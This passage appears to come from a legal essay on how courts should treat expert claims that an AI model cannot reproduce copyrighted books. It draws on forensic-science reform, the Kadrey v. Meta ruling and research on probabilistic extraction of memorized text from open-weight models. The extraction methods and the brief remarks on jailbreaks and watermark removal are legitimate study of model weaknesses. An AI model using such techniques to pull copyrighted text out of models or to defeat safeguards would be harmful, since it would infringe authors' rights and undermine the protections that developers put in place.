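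Suppose the evidence persuades a judge that there is a 40 per cent chance that the model can reproduce a book. Authors who have to prove that it can will lose, because the standard of proof is "more likely than not". If the judge then writes that the model "is not capable" of reproducing the book, readers will think the judge ruled that possibility out. It would be accurate to write "The authors did not prove that the model can reproduce the book".

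If the developer had to prove inability by the same standard, a 60 per cent probability of inability would still be enough for it to win. The burden of proof in a civil case therefore matters in principle only when the evidence is exactly balanced. It matters much more in practice, because the party that bears it loses unless it first produces enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in its favour.

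The burden under Rule 702 is separate, and it always falls on the party that offers the opinion. Even if a developer has nothing to prove about its model, it must justify its expert's claim that the model cannot do something. It can avoid this burden if its expert only points out flaws in the authors' extraction tests, such as prompts that contained most of the answer, without making that claim. A developer that wants a finding that its model cannot do something, perhaps to cite to regulators or customers, should have to offer evidence for it.

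### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the Advisory Committee published a draft Rule 707 on "machine-generated evidence". The draft covered such evidence when a party offered it without an expert witness and Rule 702 would have applied if a witness had given it. A court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, wanted to close a gap in the rules. Rule 702 already requires an expert who relies on a program to justify that reliance. But if a technician who knows only which button to press presents the program's conclusion, the court may apply only the authenticity rules, which set a lower standard and mainly concern whether an item is what the party says it is.

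Capra counted 59 comments on the draft in the memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI outputs often function like expert testimony. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Capra called this a misconception because such evidence is easier to admit without the rule. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) criticized the exemption for simple instruments, objecting that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples, does not produce machine-generated evidence. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

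On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof, such as convincing validation studies, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. Furman, who chairs the committee, said the committee wanted technology experts to examine this version in the autumn before any new round of public comment. The Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, therefore received Rule 707 only as an information item for its meeting on 3 and 4 June.

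Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 now looks more likely to be shelved than adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. The advisory committee scheduled its autumn meeting for Boston in October, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that represents the defence side in civil litigation, describes the event as a symposium on whether the rule is necessary at all. Approval in Boston would have been only an early step, since a rule also has to pass the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three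 years from taking effect.

Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not govern most inability claims. Suppose a company submits a printout in which an AI system analyses a rival's model and concludes that the model cannot reproduce a novel. If no expert testifies, the printout takes the place of an expert opinion, and Rule 707 would apply. If a computer scientist tests the model and testifies to the same conclusion, she is an expert witness, and Rule 702 already applies. Rule 702 would still apply if she used an AI program to score the outputs, though she would have to show that the program scores them reliably.

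The draft would also not apply to some model outputs. If a model prints a chapter of the novel, the authors can offer the chapter as evidence of what the model did. The chapter expresses no expert opinion, so the court would ask mainly whether the printout is genuine.

The revised committee note is still useful for judging inability claims. It recommends asking whether anyone has validated a system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. Under Rule 702, a judge can already ask the same questions about a developer's tests of its own model. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

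### England's rules on expert reports

English civil courts control expert evidence more by regulating what experts put in their reports than by excluding unreliable opinions. Juries are rare in English civil trials, so the judge who hears the expert usually also decides the facts. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules limits expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires and places the expert's duty to the court above any obligation to the party who pays. Its practice direction requires experts to summarise the range of opinion on a disputed matter, give reasons for their own view, and state any qualification to it. An expert who writes that a model cannot reproduce a book should therefore say in the report that other specialists would have used more prompts or a different decoding procedure.

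The judge can also order the two sides' experts to meet and list what they agree and disagree about. In a case about an AI model, they could agree on the version, the permitted methods and the number of attempts before either runs a test. American judges can arrange something similar, but in England it is a routine part of preparing a case.

The English approach still depends on the other side to challenge a weak claim. In *TUI v Griffiths* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a party who wants the judge to reject an expert's evidence must normally challenge it in cross-examination, though one exception is an opinion given without reasoning. A judge may therefore reject an unexplained claim that a model cannot do something, even if nobody challenges it. If the expert gives plausible reasons, the claim may stand unless the opponent knows enough about language models to ask what the expert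 left out.

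## What the reform of forensic science teaches

For most of the twentieth century, few defence lawyers knew what to ask a firearms examiner, and few judges questioned examiners themselves. Firearms examination is one of the pattern-matching disciplines, in which an examiner compares two marks, such as fingerprints or scratches on bullets, and judges by eye whether they have the same source. Declaring a match implies that no other gun could have left those scratches, which is a claim of inability. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) lets examiners declare a match when the chance that another tool made the marks is so remote as to be "a practical impossibility". For decades nobody measured how often examiners were wrong.

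American courts were at first sceptical of experts who said they could match a bullet to a gun. In 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court called it "preposterous" for a police officer to claim to know which revolver had fired a bullet. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a review of more than 300 rulings, traces the courts' change in attitude to Major Calvin Goddard, who promoted a microscope that shows two bullets side by side. By the 1960s courts across the country accepted such experts.

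The general-acceptance test from *Frye* did little to stop courts from admitting forensic methods without examining them. *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023), a paper for appellate judges, reports that judges who asked only voiceprint examiners whether their technique for identifying speakers was generally accepted always admitted it, while judges who also asked acoustic engineers, linguists and statisticians always excluded it. Courts also relied on one another's decisions. In 1999 Kentucky's highest court upheld microscopic hair comparison because five earlier decisions had admitted it, although none of the five had examined the method.

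Some forensic experts claimed zero or almost zero error. In *United States v. Mitchell*, a fingerprint case decided on appeal in 2004, an FBI witness said that the method itself had an error rate of zero and attributed any mistakes to the people applying it. By that definition, no mistake could count against the method. In 2009 the head of the FBI's firearms unit cited studies with almost no errors and wrote that a qualified examiner "will rarely if ever commit a false-positive error".

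### Three reviews from outside the crime laboratory

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, published by the National Academy of Sciences in 2009, concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source with a high degree of certainty. It found too few studies of firearms analysis "to understand the reliability and repeatability of the methods". It also rejected claims of zero error as scientifically implausible.

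The second review examined what experts had told juries. After DNA tests cleared several people convicted partly on hair evidence, the FBI began re-examining nearly 3,000 cases with the Justice Department and two defence organisations. By April 2015 the reviewers had read the transcripts of 268 trials in which an FBI examiner's testimony about hair helped incriminate the defendant. They found erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96 per cent, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. The defendant had received a death sentence in at least 35 of the cases, and the testimony contained errors in 33 of those. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) adds that 26 of 28 analysts had given erroneous testimony or written erroneous reports.

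These figures count overstatements, not false matches, and an overstated match may still be correct. Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes the main types of overstatement. Some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Others gave a probability for the match without data to support it, or cited the number of hairs they had compared in their careers as if it measured their accuracy. FBI researchers did find false matches in 2002, when they used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable. Nine pairs, or 11 per cent, came from different people.

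The third review came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) set two tests:

- Foundational validity: studies must show that the method, as a method, gives repeatable, reproducible and accurate results at a known error rate.
- Validity as applied: the particular examiner must be able to use the method reliably and must have done so in the case at hand.

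Neither experience nor professional standing satisfies either test. Fingerprint comparison passed the first test, although PCAST warned that false positives were more common than jurors would probably expect. Firearms examination failed it because only one study had a suitable design.

Both tests apply readily to a claim that a model cannot do something. For foundational validity, the expert would need evidence that her procedure usually detects models that can reproduce a book. For validity as applied, she would need to have used it competently on the model in dispute. A careful expert can meet the second requirement without meeting the first, as many firearms examiners did.

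### How a black-box study measures error

PCAST wanted proof from black-box studies, in which researchers fire bullets from known guns, or collect fingerprints from known fingers, and send examiners pairs to compare. Only the researchers know the right answers. They treat each examiner as a black box, recording the answers without trying to follow the reasoning. A false positive is a declared match between marks from different sources. A false negative is an exclusion (firearms examiners call it an elimination) when the marks come from the same source.

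In the FBI's fingerprint study, published in 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. Five examiners declared a false match, for an overall false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Wrong exclusions were far more common, making up 7.5 per cent of the decisions on matching pairs, and 85 per cent of examiners made at least one. Seventy-two of the examiners were retested about seven months later and repeated 89 per cent of their identifications and 90 per cent of their exclusions.

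The FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a federal research centre in Iowa, then ran a similar study of firearms, described in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021). FBI staff fired 28,250 shots from guns chosen because their marks are hard to compare. Volunteer examiners received packets of 15 bullet sets and 15 cartridge-case sets. Each set had one item of unknown origin and two from a single known gun. About a third of the sets were true matches. The researchers kept the staff who dealt with the examiners apart from those who knew the answers.

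The round that measured accuracy had 173 examiners. For bullets, the estimated false-positive rate was 0.66 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 1.42) and the false-negative rate was 2.87 per cent (1.89 to 4.26). For cartridge cases, the rates were 0.93 and 1.87 per cent. Most examiners made no such errors with bullets, while the six most error-prone made 33 of the 112 errors in the round. An average rate can therefore understate a weak examiner's error rate and overstate a good one's.

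Later rounds tested repeatability, which is how often an examiner reaches the same conclusion about the same items twice, and reproducibility, which is how often two examiners agree. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) reports that examiners repeated their own conclusions on 79 per cent of matching bullet sets and 65 per cent of non-matching ones. Different examiners agreed on 68 per cent of matching sets and only 31 per cent of non-matching ones. Some of the disagreement was between grades of "inconclusive", but in 16 of 960 repeated comparisons of matching bullets, an examiner declared a match on one occasion and an elimination on the other.

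The study's own report nevertheless called repeatability high because examiners agreed with themselves more often than chance would predict. Dorfman and Valliant reply that almost anyone with some skill does better than chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect consistency. The combined results for non-matching bullets, with $P_o = 0.647$ and $P_e = 0.280$, give a kappa of about 0.51. Dorfman and Valliant would want at least 0.8 for evidence that can send someone to prison.

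A study's design can affect the error rate it measures more than the examiners' skill does. Four older firearms studies used closed sets, in which every unknown bullet had a match in the packet, so an examiner could find the last matches by elimination. PCAST calculated a false-positive rate of 1 in 5,103 for these studies. It calculated a rate of 1 in 66 for the one study it considered well designed, an earlier Ames experiment with independent comparisons.

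### What to do with "inconclusive"

A firearms examiner may also answer "inconclusive". In the FBI/Ames study, examiners gave that answer for 1,861 of 2,842 non-matching bullet sets, declared 961 eliminations and made 20 false matches. Depending on how an analyst treats the inconclusive answers, the same data give very different error rates:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, bullets from different guns | Error rate, bullets from the same gun |
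|---|---|---|
| Counted as not wrong | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Counted as wrong | 66.2% | 23.4% |

Chumbley and colleagues used the first method. They argue that "inconclusive" is the proper answer for some bullets because they carry too few usable marks. Critics reply that an examiner who gives that answer to every hard question will look almost infallible. Both have a point, and to settle the matter a study would have to establish separately which pairs carry enough information. Without that, a jury cannot learn from either figure, 0.7 or 66.2 per cent, how often examiners are wrong in real cases.

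Examiners may also choose "inconclusive" more often when they know a case is a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a Houston laboratory that slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Some examiners recognised the mock cases, one because a gun smelled too old for a recent crime. A 2025 analysis by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues found that examiners who recognised a mock case were 43.5 per cent more likely to call it inconclusive. The analysis covers only 11 examiners at one laboratory, other researchers dispute it, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation.

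AI tests can also produce inconclusive results. Suppose an expert tests whether a chatbot can continue passages from a novel. She sends it 10,000 prompts, and it refuses 6,000 and fails on the other 4,000. She should report 4,000 failures and 6,000 inconclusive results, rather than no success in 10,000 attempts, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have continued the text.

### Eliminations, the neglected error

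The closest forensic parallel to the claim that a model did not and could not produce a particular text is the elimination, a statement that a mark did not come from a given gun. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the reformers neglected eliminations. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2024) reviewed 28 studies of firearms examination and found that only 45 per cent reported both false-positive and false-negative rates. Even PCAST's table of firearms studies gives only false-positive rates.

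A false positive rate can be worthless without the false negative rate, and vice versa. As Cuellar points out, an examiner who eliminated every gun as the source would never make a false match. Likewise, an extraction test that never found anything would never lead to a false accusation against a developer.

She suggests that the neglect may come from the law's old preference for letting the guilty go free over convicting the innocent. A wrong elimination usually helps a suspect, so it seems the lesser evil. That reasoning does not apply when a company says its model cannot do something, because a wrong statement benefits the company itself.

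Eliminations have also been neglected because they look easy. If a bullet has six grooves and the gun's barrel would leave five, common sense seems enough to rule out the gun. Features like the number of grooves are called class characteristics because they come from the gun's design, not from wear or chance imperfections. Cuellar cites a test in which 29 of 67 participants failed to exclude an item that the designers had meant them to exclude on class characteristics. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners attributed about a third of their eliminations to class characteristics, although every comparison involved guns of the same make and model. Even when an examiner confidently explains an elimination, we still need to measure how often eliminations are wrong. The same applies when an engineer explains that a model "obviously" cannot store a book because its weights are too small.

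The FBI/Ames figures also show that an elimination can be much weaker evidence than a declared match. Examiners declared a match for 76.6 per cent of matching bullet sets and 0.7 per cent of non-matching ones, so a declared match was about 109 times as likely if the bullets really matched. They declared an elimination for 33.8 per cent of non-matching sets and 2.9 per cent of matching ones, so an elimination was only about 12 times as likely if the bullets did not match. If police sent a laboratory 1,000 sets, of which 900 really matched, examiners with these rates would wrongly eliminate about 26 of the 900 and correctly eliminate about 34 of the other 100. More than two in five eliminations would be wrong, even though the false-negative rate is below 3 per cent.

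These numbers may be too pessimistic for ordinary casework. Many volunteers said they were reluctant to eliminate a gun without having it in hand or knowing how many shots it had fired since the questioned bullet. Some laboratories forbid eliminations when class characteristics agree. With more information, examiners might make more correct eliminations, but the study did not measure that.

Ruling out some guns can also incriminate another. If police have three guns and an examiner rules out two, suspicion falls on the third, even if its marks are a poor match. Cuellar notes that this inference is sound only if the gun that fired the bullet is among the three and both eliminations are right. She wants examiners not to know how many candidate guns the police have, and to warn investigators against identifying a gun by elimination. Something similar could happen if a forbidden image might have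 come from any of three image generators and experts for two of the companies testified that their products cannot make it. Suspicion would then fall on the third company, even if one of the experts' tests was wrong.

### What changed in court, and what did not

More than half of the rulings in *Judging Firearms Evidence* date from 2009 or later. In 1993, *Daubert* gave judges the power to ask about error rates, but they began to use it in earnest only after reports by outside scientists showed them what was missing.

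Most of these judges limited the expert's wording instead of excluding the evidence. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, D.C., allowed a firearms examiner to say at most that the recovered gun "cannot be excluded as the source" of a cartridge case. The Justice Department's rules for its own firearms examiners forbid them to claim infallibility or a zero error rate, to say that a mark came from one gun "to the exclusion of all other" guns, or to cite the number of examinations they have performed as a measure of accuracy. The examiners may still report a "source identification" or a "source exclusion".

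Maryland's highest court went further in the case of Kobina Abruquah, whom a jury had convicted of murdering his roommate. The trial judge had barred the firearms examiner from claiming "practical certainty" but let him tell the jury that the bullets had come from Abruquah's revolver. Chief Justice Matthew Fader's majority opinion in *Abruquah v. State* (2023) held that the judge should not have allowed that testimony. Fader concluded that the studies could support an opinion that the marks were "consistent or inconsistent" with bullets from a known gun, but not an unqualified opinion that the bullets came from it. The court ordered a new trial by four votes to three, Newsday reported.

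AFTE objected that the ruling was vague about what counts as "unqualified", underestimated jurors, and could reduce examiners to saying "consistent with". The ruling also barely examines the evidence for eliminations. A juror who hears that the marks are "inconsistent" with a gun may well conclude that the gun did not fire the bullet, but the research supporting that conclusion is weaker than the research supporting a match.

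A few judges have excluded firearms examiners' testimony altogether. In *People v. Winfield* (2023), a judge in Cook County, Illinois, put its value as evidence at a "big zero". But Undark reports that many courts still follow precedent and admit it. In August 2025 a Maryland appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner’s Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025).

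Changing how examiners word their testimony may also have only a limited effect. *Judging Firearms Evidence* cites an experiment in which the phrase "cannot exclude" influenced mock jurors' verdicts, but expresses doubt that restricting phrasing is enough to teach jurors the limits of the method. Restricting phrasing also does nothing to reduce examiners' errors.

### PCAST's critics

Beyond careful wording, PCAST recommended that prosecutors stop offering evidence from methods without foundational validity and that federal judges refuse to admit it, overruling precedent if necessary, according to a summary by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The Justice Department declined to follow this advice in 2016 and published a longer rebuttal in January 2021. The department argued that PCAST had treated a skilled visual judgment as if it were a measurement, and that a method can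 be valid without passing several black-box studies of one prescribed design.

PCAST (2017), an addendum responding to earlier criticism, argued that an examiner who claims to identify a source is making an empirical claim, and that only tests on samples with known answers can show how often such claims are true. This seems right about error rates. Someone can know that a method works without a black-box study, but they need one to know whether it fails once in 66 times or once in 5,103.

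Critics have since turned to the studies themselves. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) found serious flaws throughout the 28 studies they reviewed. The researchers who ran the studies had not calculated how many guns and examiners they needed, and their volunteer examiners and guns did not represent real casework. Most had also mishandled inconclusive answers and missing data. Of the 250 examiners who signed up for the FBI/Ames study, only 105 stayed long enough for the tests of consistency. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that the error rate of firearms examination remains unknown.

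Chin, Growns and colleagues, in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, question whether such flaws justify dismissing a study. Their caution is useful for AI, since no test of a model will be perfect either. If it is clear which way a flaw biases a result, the result can still set a limit. A study that leaves out the hardest cases probably underestimates the error rate, so a court can treat its figure as a minimum but cannot rely on it to show that the error rate is low.

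Newer experiments have not ended the dispute either. Max Guyll and colleagues tested 228 firearms examiners in a 2023 study and reported that more than 99 per cent of their conclusive answers were correct, for both matching and non-matching pairs. When inconclusive answers were included, the share of correct answers fell to 93.4 per cent for matching pairs and 63.5 per cent for non-matching pairs. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence* that the study misused a statistical method and drew a highly biased conclusion from its data.

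### How far the analogy goes

The hair examiners had usually seen that two hairs looked alike, but they overstated what this showed. An AI expert who says a model cannot do something because it never succeeded in tests makes the same kind of mistake.

Experts with a stake in the answer are also a problem in both fields. Saks cites an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to assess the same case files and randomly told them which side had hired them. The experts tended to favour that side without being prompted. Institutions can add to the pressure. In Washington, D.C., a crime laboratory linked two killings to one gun, but independent examiners found that two guns were involved. The laboratory's own staff then agreed with the examiners, but managers changed the finding to "inconclusive". The accrediting body suspended the laboratory. A developer that tests its own model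 has a similar interest in the answer and often controls who else may test the model.

The analogy also weakens because models change. A bullet in an evidence bag will look much the same in ten years, but a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight, and an error rate measured on the old version may then be out of date. Models with open weights are the exception. A saved copy of the weights doesn't change, so it is more stable evidence than a gun, whose barrel wears with use.

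Testing a model is also much faster and cheaper than testing firearms examiners. The FBI/Ames study needed two years of mailings to collect 20,130 comparisons, while an AI laboratory can run that many prompts in an afternoon. AI experts therefore have less excuse than firearms examiners for lacking good studies. To copy the black-box design, an independent body could take ten copies of a model that has never seen a certain novel, train five of them until they can reproduce it, and ask the expert to identify those five. Many such trials, with books that are easier and harder to extract, would give a court a much better estimate of the expert's false-negative rate than tests on books that others have already extracted. The main limitation is that a text planted for the test may be easier to extract than one that appeared once in billions of pages of training data.

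The most serious difference from bullet comparison is that users may actively try to defeat an AI safeguard. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined three methods of watermarking, in which a developer hides a statistical pattern in generated text so that software can recognise it later. The paper scored each method on a 60-point scale of readiness for use in court. One of them, Unigram, reached the pass mark of 40 even though its detector missed 83 per cent of watermarked texts. The error rates of all three also varied so much with the settings and with attempts to remove the watermark that no single figure would hold from case to case. A forensic laboratory that measures its examiners' errors on last year's bullets can reasonably expect similar errors this year, but a developer that tests its safeguard against last year's jailbreaks cannot, because people will have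 invented new ones since.

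## The Llama finding and what later measurement showed

The claim that Llama "is not capable" of reproducing enough text to matter came from tests by two experts. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for downloading their books from unlicensed online libraries and training Llama on them. Judge Vince Chhabria's fair use analysis gave the most weight to whether this harmed the market for the books. If Llama could print large parts of a book, people might read the output instead of buying a copy. The plaintiffs spent little time on this argument and concentrated on the fees they might have earned by licensing the books for training.

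### The experts' tests

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes tests by experts on both sides. Meta's expert, Ungar, used prompts designed to draw out training data, but could not get any Llama model to generate more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The authors' expert, Cristina Lopes, got 50 tokens in 60 per cent of her tests with the Llama model "best at regurgitation". According to the court, she also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. The court concluded that Llama "cannot currently be used to read or otherwise meaningfully access" them.

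Lopes had said less than that. In an exchange quoted in Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), a lawyer asked her to confirm that she was "not offering any opinion" that Llama could reproduce a significant percentage of the books, and she answered, "Correct." An expert who offers no opinion that a model can do something has not testified that it cannot. The difference may not have changed the result, since the authors still had no expert to testify that Llama could do more.

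The court's wording also grew stronger within the order. One part reports what the experts managed to obtain, while another states that Llama "will not produce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books". Yet Meta itself summarised Lopes's testimony as showing "only a few passages" from any book. Three 50-token passages would total about 110 words, so the court's statement can be true only of one passage at a time. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case goes further and says Llama "did not regurgitate any works".

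The plaintiffs had some evidence pointing the other way. The *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes an internal Meta message that "Llama is annoyingly good at quoting books". It also cites a Meta witness, Esiobu, who had seen even fine-tuned Llama models repeat training text. Meta quoted the same witness as saying the rate of repetition was "very close to zero". Both statements can be true, because a model with a low average rate can still copy heavily from a few books.

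### Was 50 tokens the model's limit or the test's?

If an expert's software stops after 50 tokens, or compares only the first 50 with the book, no result can exceed 50, however much the model has memorized. Neither side's brief shows whether this happened in *Kadrey*. Ungar testified that on average "one short passage of roughly 50 tokens" per book could be reconstructed "with some statistical probability". "Roughly" may mean he measured how far the model got, but it would also fit a fixed length.

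In Lopes's result, 50 tokens was probably the length the tests looked for, rather than the point where Llama ran out of memorized text. If Llama had run out, the matches should have varied in length, with some ending after 30 tokens and others after 80, and it would be odd for 60 per cent of them to end at the same round number. Fifty tokens is also the length used in a standard extraction test, which gives a model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Her figure would then show how often Llama passed the test, but not how far it could have continued.

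Researchers use 50 tokens because a distinctive passage of that length is very unlikely to match by chance. They treat an exact match as the minimum proof that a model has memorized the passage, and would consider success in 60 per cent of tests strong evidence. The court treated 50 tokens as the most Llama could reproduce, and so as evidence that it posed no threat to book sales. A model may well have memorized many short passages without giving anyone a substitute for the book, but the tests cannot show that Llama would have stopped after 50 tokens.

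That matters for the court's comparison with Google Books. Another court had found that search tool to be fair use even though its scattered snippets could add up to 16 per cent of a book. Chhabria noted that a coherent block of that size would raise a different question. In a 100,000-word novel, such a block would be 16,000 words long, and a test that covers about 37 words at a time cannot detect it.

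### Calculating a probability instead of counting outputs

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, developed a way to examine a whole book. They had released a first version before the ruling, but by then the parties' experts had already written their reports and testified. The method, called probabilistic extraction, works as follows:

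1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book and split them into a 50-token prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a 50-token suffix, which is the text the model should produce.
2. Run all 100 tokens through the model once. At each position in the suffix, record the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the book's actual text up to that point.
3. Multiply the 50 probabilities. The product, $p_z$, is the chance that the model would continue the prefix with exactly the right suffix.
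4. Count the suffix as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.1 per cent, or one in 1,000. To reach this, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 per cent each.
5. Move the window forward by ten characters and repeat until the end of the book.

*The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 windows. They overlap heavily because outsiders rarely know how a developer divided the text during training, and a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another. The researchers then calculate the book's coverage at a chosen probability $\tau$:

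$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{characters inside at least one suffix with } p_z \ge \tau}{\text{all characters in the book}}.$$

Coverage of 40 per cent at $\tau = 50\%$ means that 40 per cent of the book lies in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time when given the right prefix.

An expert could instead generate text repeatedly and count the matches, but 1,000 attempts at each window of *The Great Gatsby* would require 27 million outputs and could still miss many of the rarer passages. The calculation gives the exact probability after one run per window, without generating any text. It can also distinguish a passage with a probability of one in 10,000 from one at one in a quadrillion, while counting would probably find no matches for either.

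The researchers used negative controls to check that chance matches would not meet their threshold for memorization. One was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix in it reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech. The threshold of one in 1,000 is therefore very conservative, and the results probably understate how much the models have memorized.

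The method needs the model's exact probabilities, so it suits models with public weights, while commercial chatbots require other techniques. The researchers also tested only models that continue a text, not versions trained to chat.

### Most books barely memorized, a few almost whole

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had used to train Llama. They chose half the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs.

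Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer can therefore truthfully report a tiny average while its model contains an entire novel. The differences are just as large between models and between individual books:

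| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
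| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data does not show that a model has memorized it. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. The court was right to limit its conclusion to what Llama could "currently" do, because a test of an early version would have greatly understated what a later one could reproduce.

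Longer prompts can also reveal more memorized text. With 50-token prefixes, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 per cent, but with 800-token prefixes it was nearly 80 per cent. An expert who used only short prompts would have missed most of what the model had memorized. For some books in the training data, however, longer prompts helped very little.

A model with high coverage can reproduce a book in pieces, each from its own prompt, but it can't necessarily produce the pieces in sequence. The researchers tested this in the Harry Potter experiment that Lemley and Cooper describe. They started with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly generated the next 50 tokens with beam search. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 is a perfect match.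 Most differences were in details such as spacing and capital letters, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Another expert can repeat the experiment because this form of beam search involves no random choices. Cooper and colleagues call this result an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Copies with a few words changed

Exact matching still misses copies with small differences, such as a changed comma, but a copy can infringe copyright without being exact. The court recognised that text "so similar" to a book as to infringe could threaten the book's market.

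Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, extended the method to such copies. They add up the probabilities of every continuation that differs from the true suffix by no more than a set number of tokens, $\varepsilon$:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v:\, \text{dist}(v,\, \text{suffix}) \le \varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid \text{prefix}).$$

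Here $v$ is a possible continuation, and "dist" is the number of tokens that would have to change to turn it into the original. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, an older and smaller Llama model gives the exact text a probability of 14.3 per cent. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8 and 6.7 per cent. The chance of getting a recognisable copy is therefore at least 35.8 per cent, two and a half times the exact-match figure. Greedy decoding produced one of the altered versions, so a test that used it and required an exact match would have recorded a failure.

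The full sum is impossible to calculate in practice, because for a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions differ by two substitutions or fewer. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate for a passage with a near-verbatim probability of 0.1 per cent can require about 100,000 outputs. The researchers instead use a form of beam search to find the most probable continuations, then add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs. It leaves out some close copies but never counts the same one twice, so the true probability is at least as high as the result.

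Counting close matches as well as exact ones raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent for OLMo 2 32B, another open-weight model. Some passages that had no chance of an exact match had more than an 85 per cent chance of a close one. An expert who reports no exact matches has therefore not ruled out frequent near-copies, though these figures do not measure how much of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books Llama would reproduce with small changes.

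### What the measurements mean for the *Kadrey* plaintiffs

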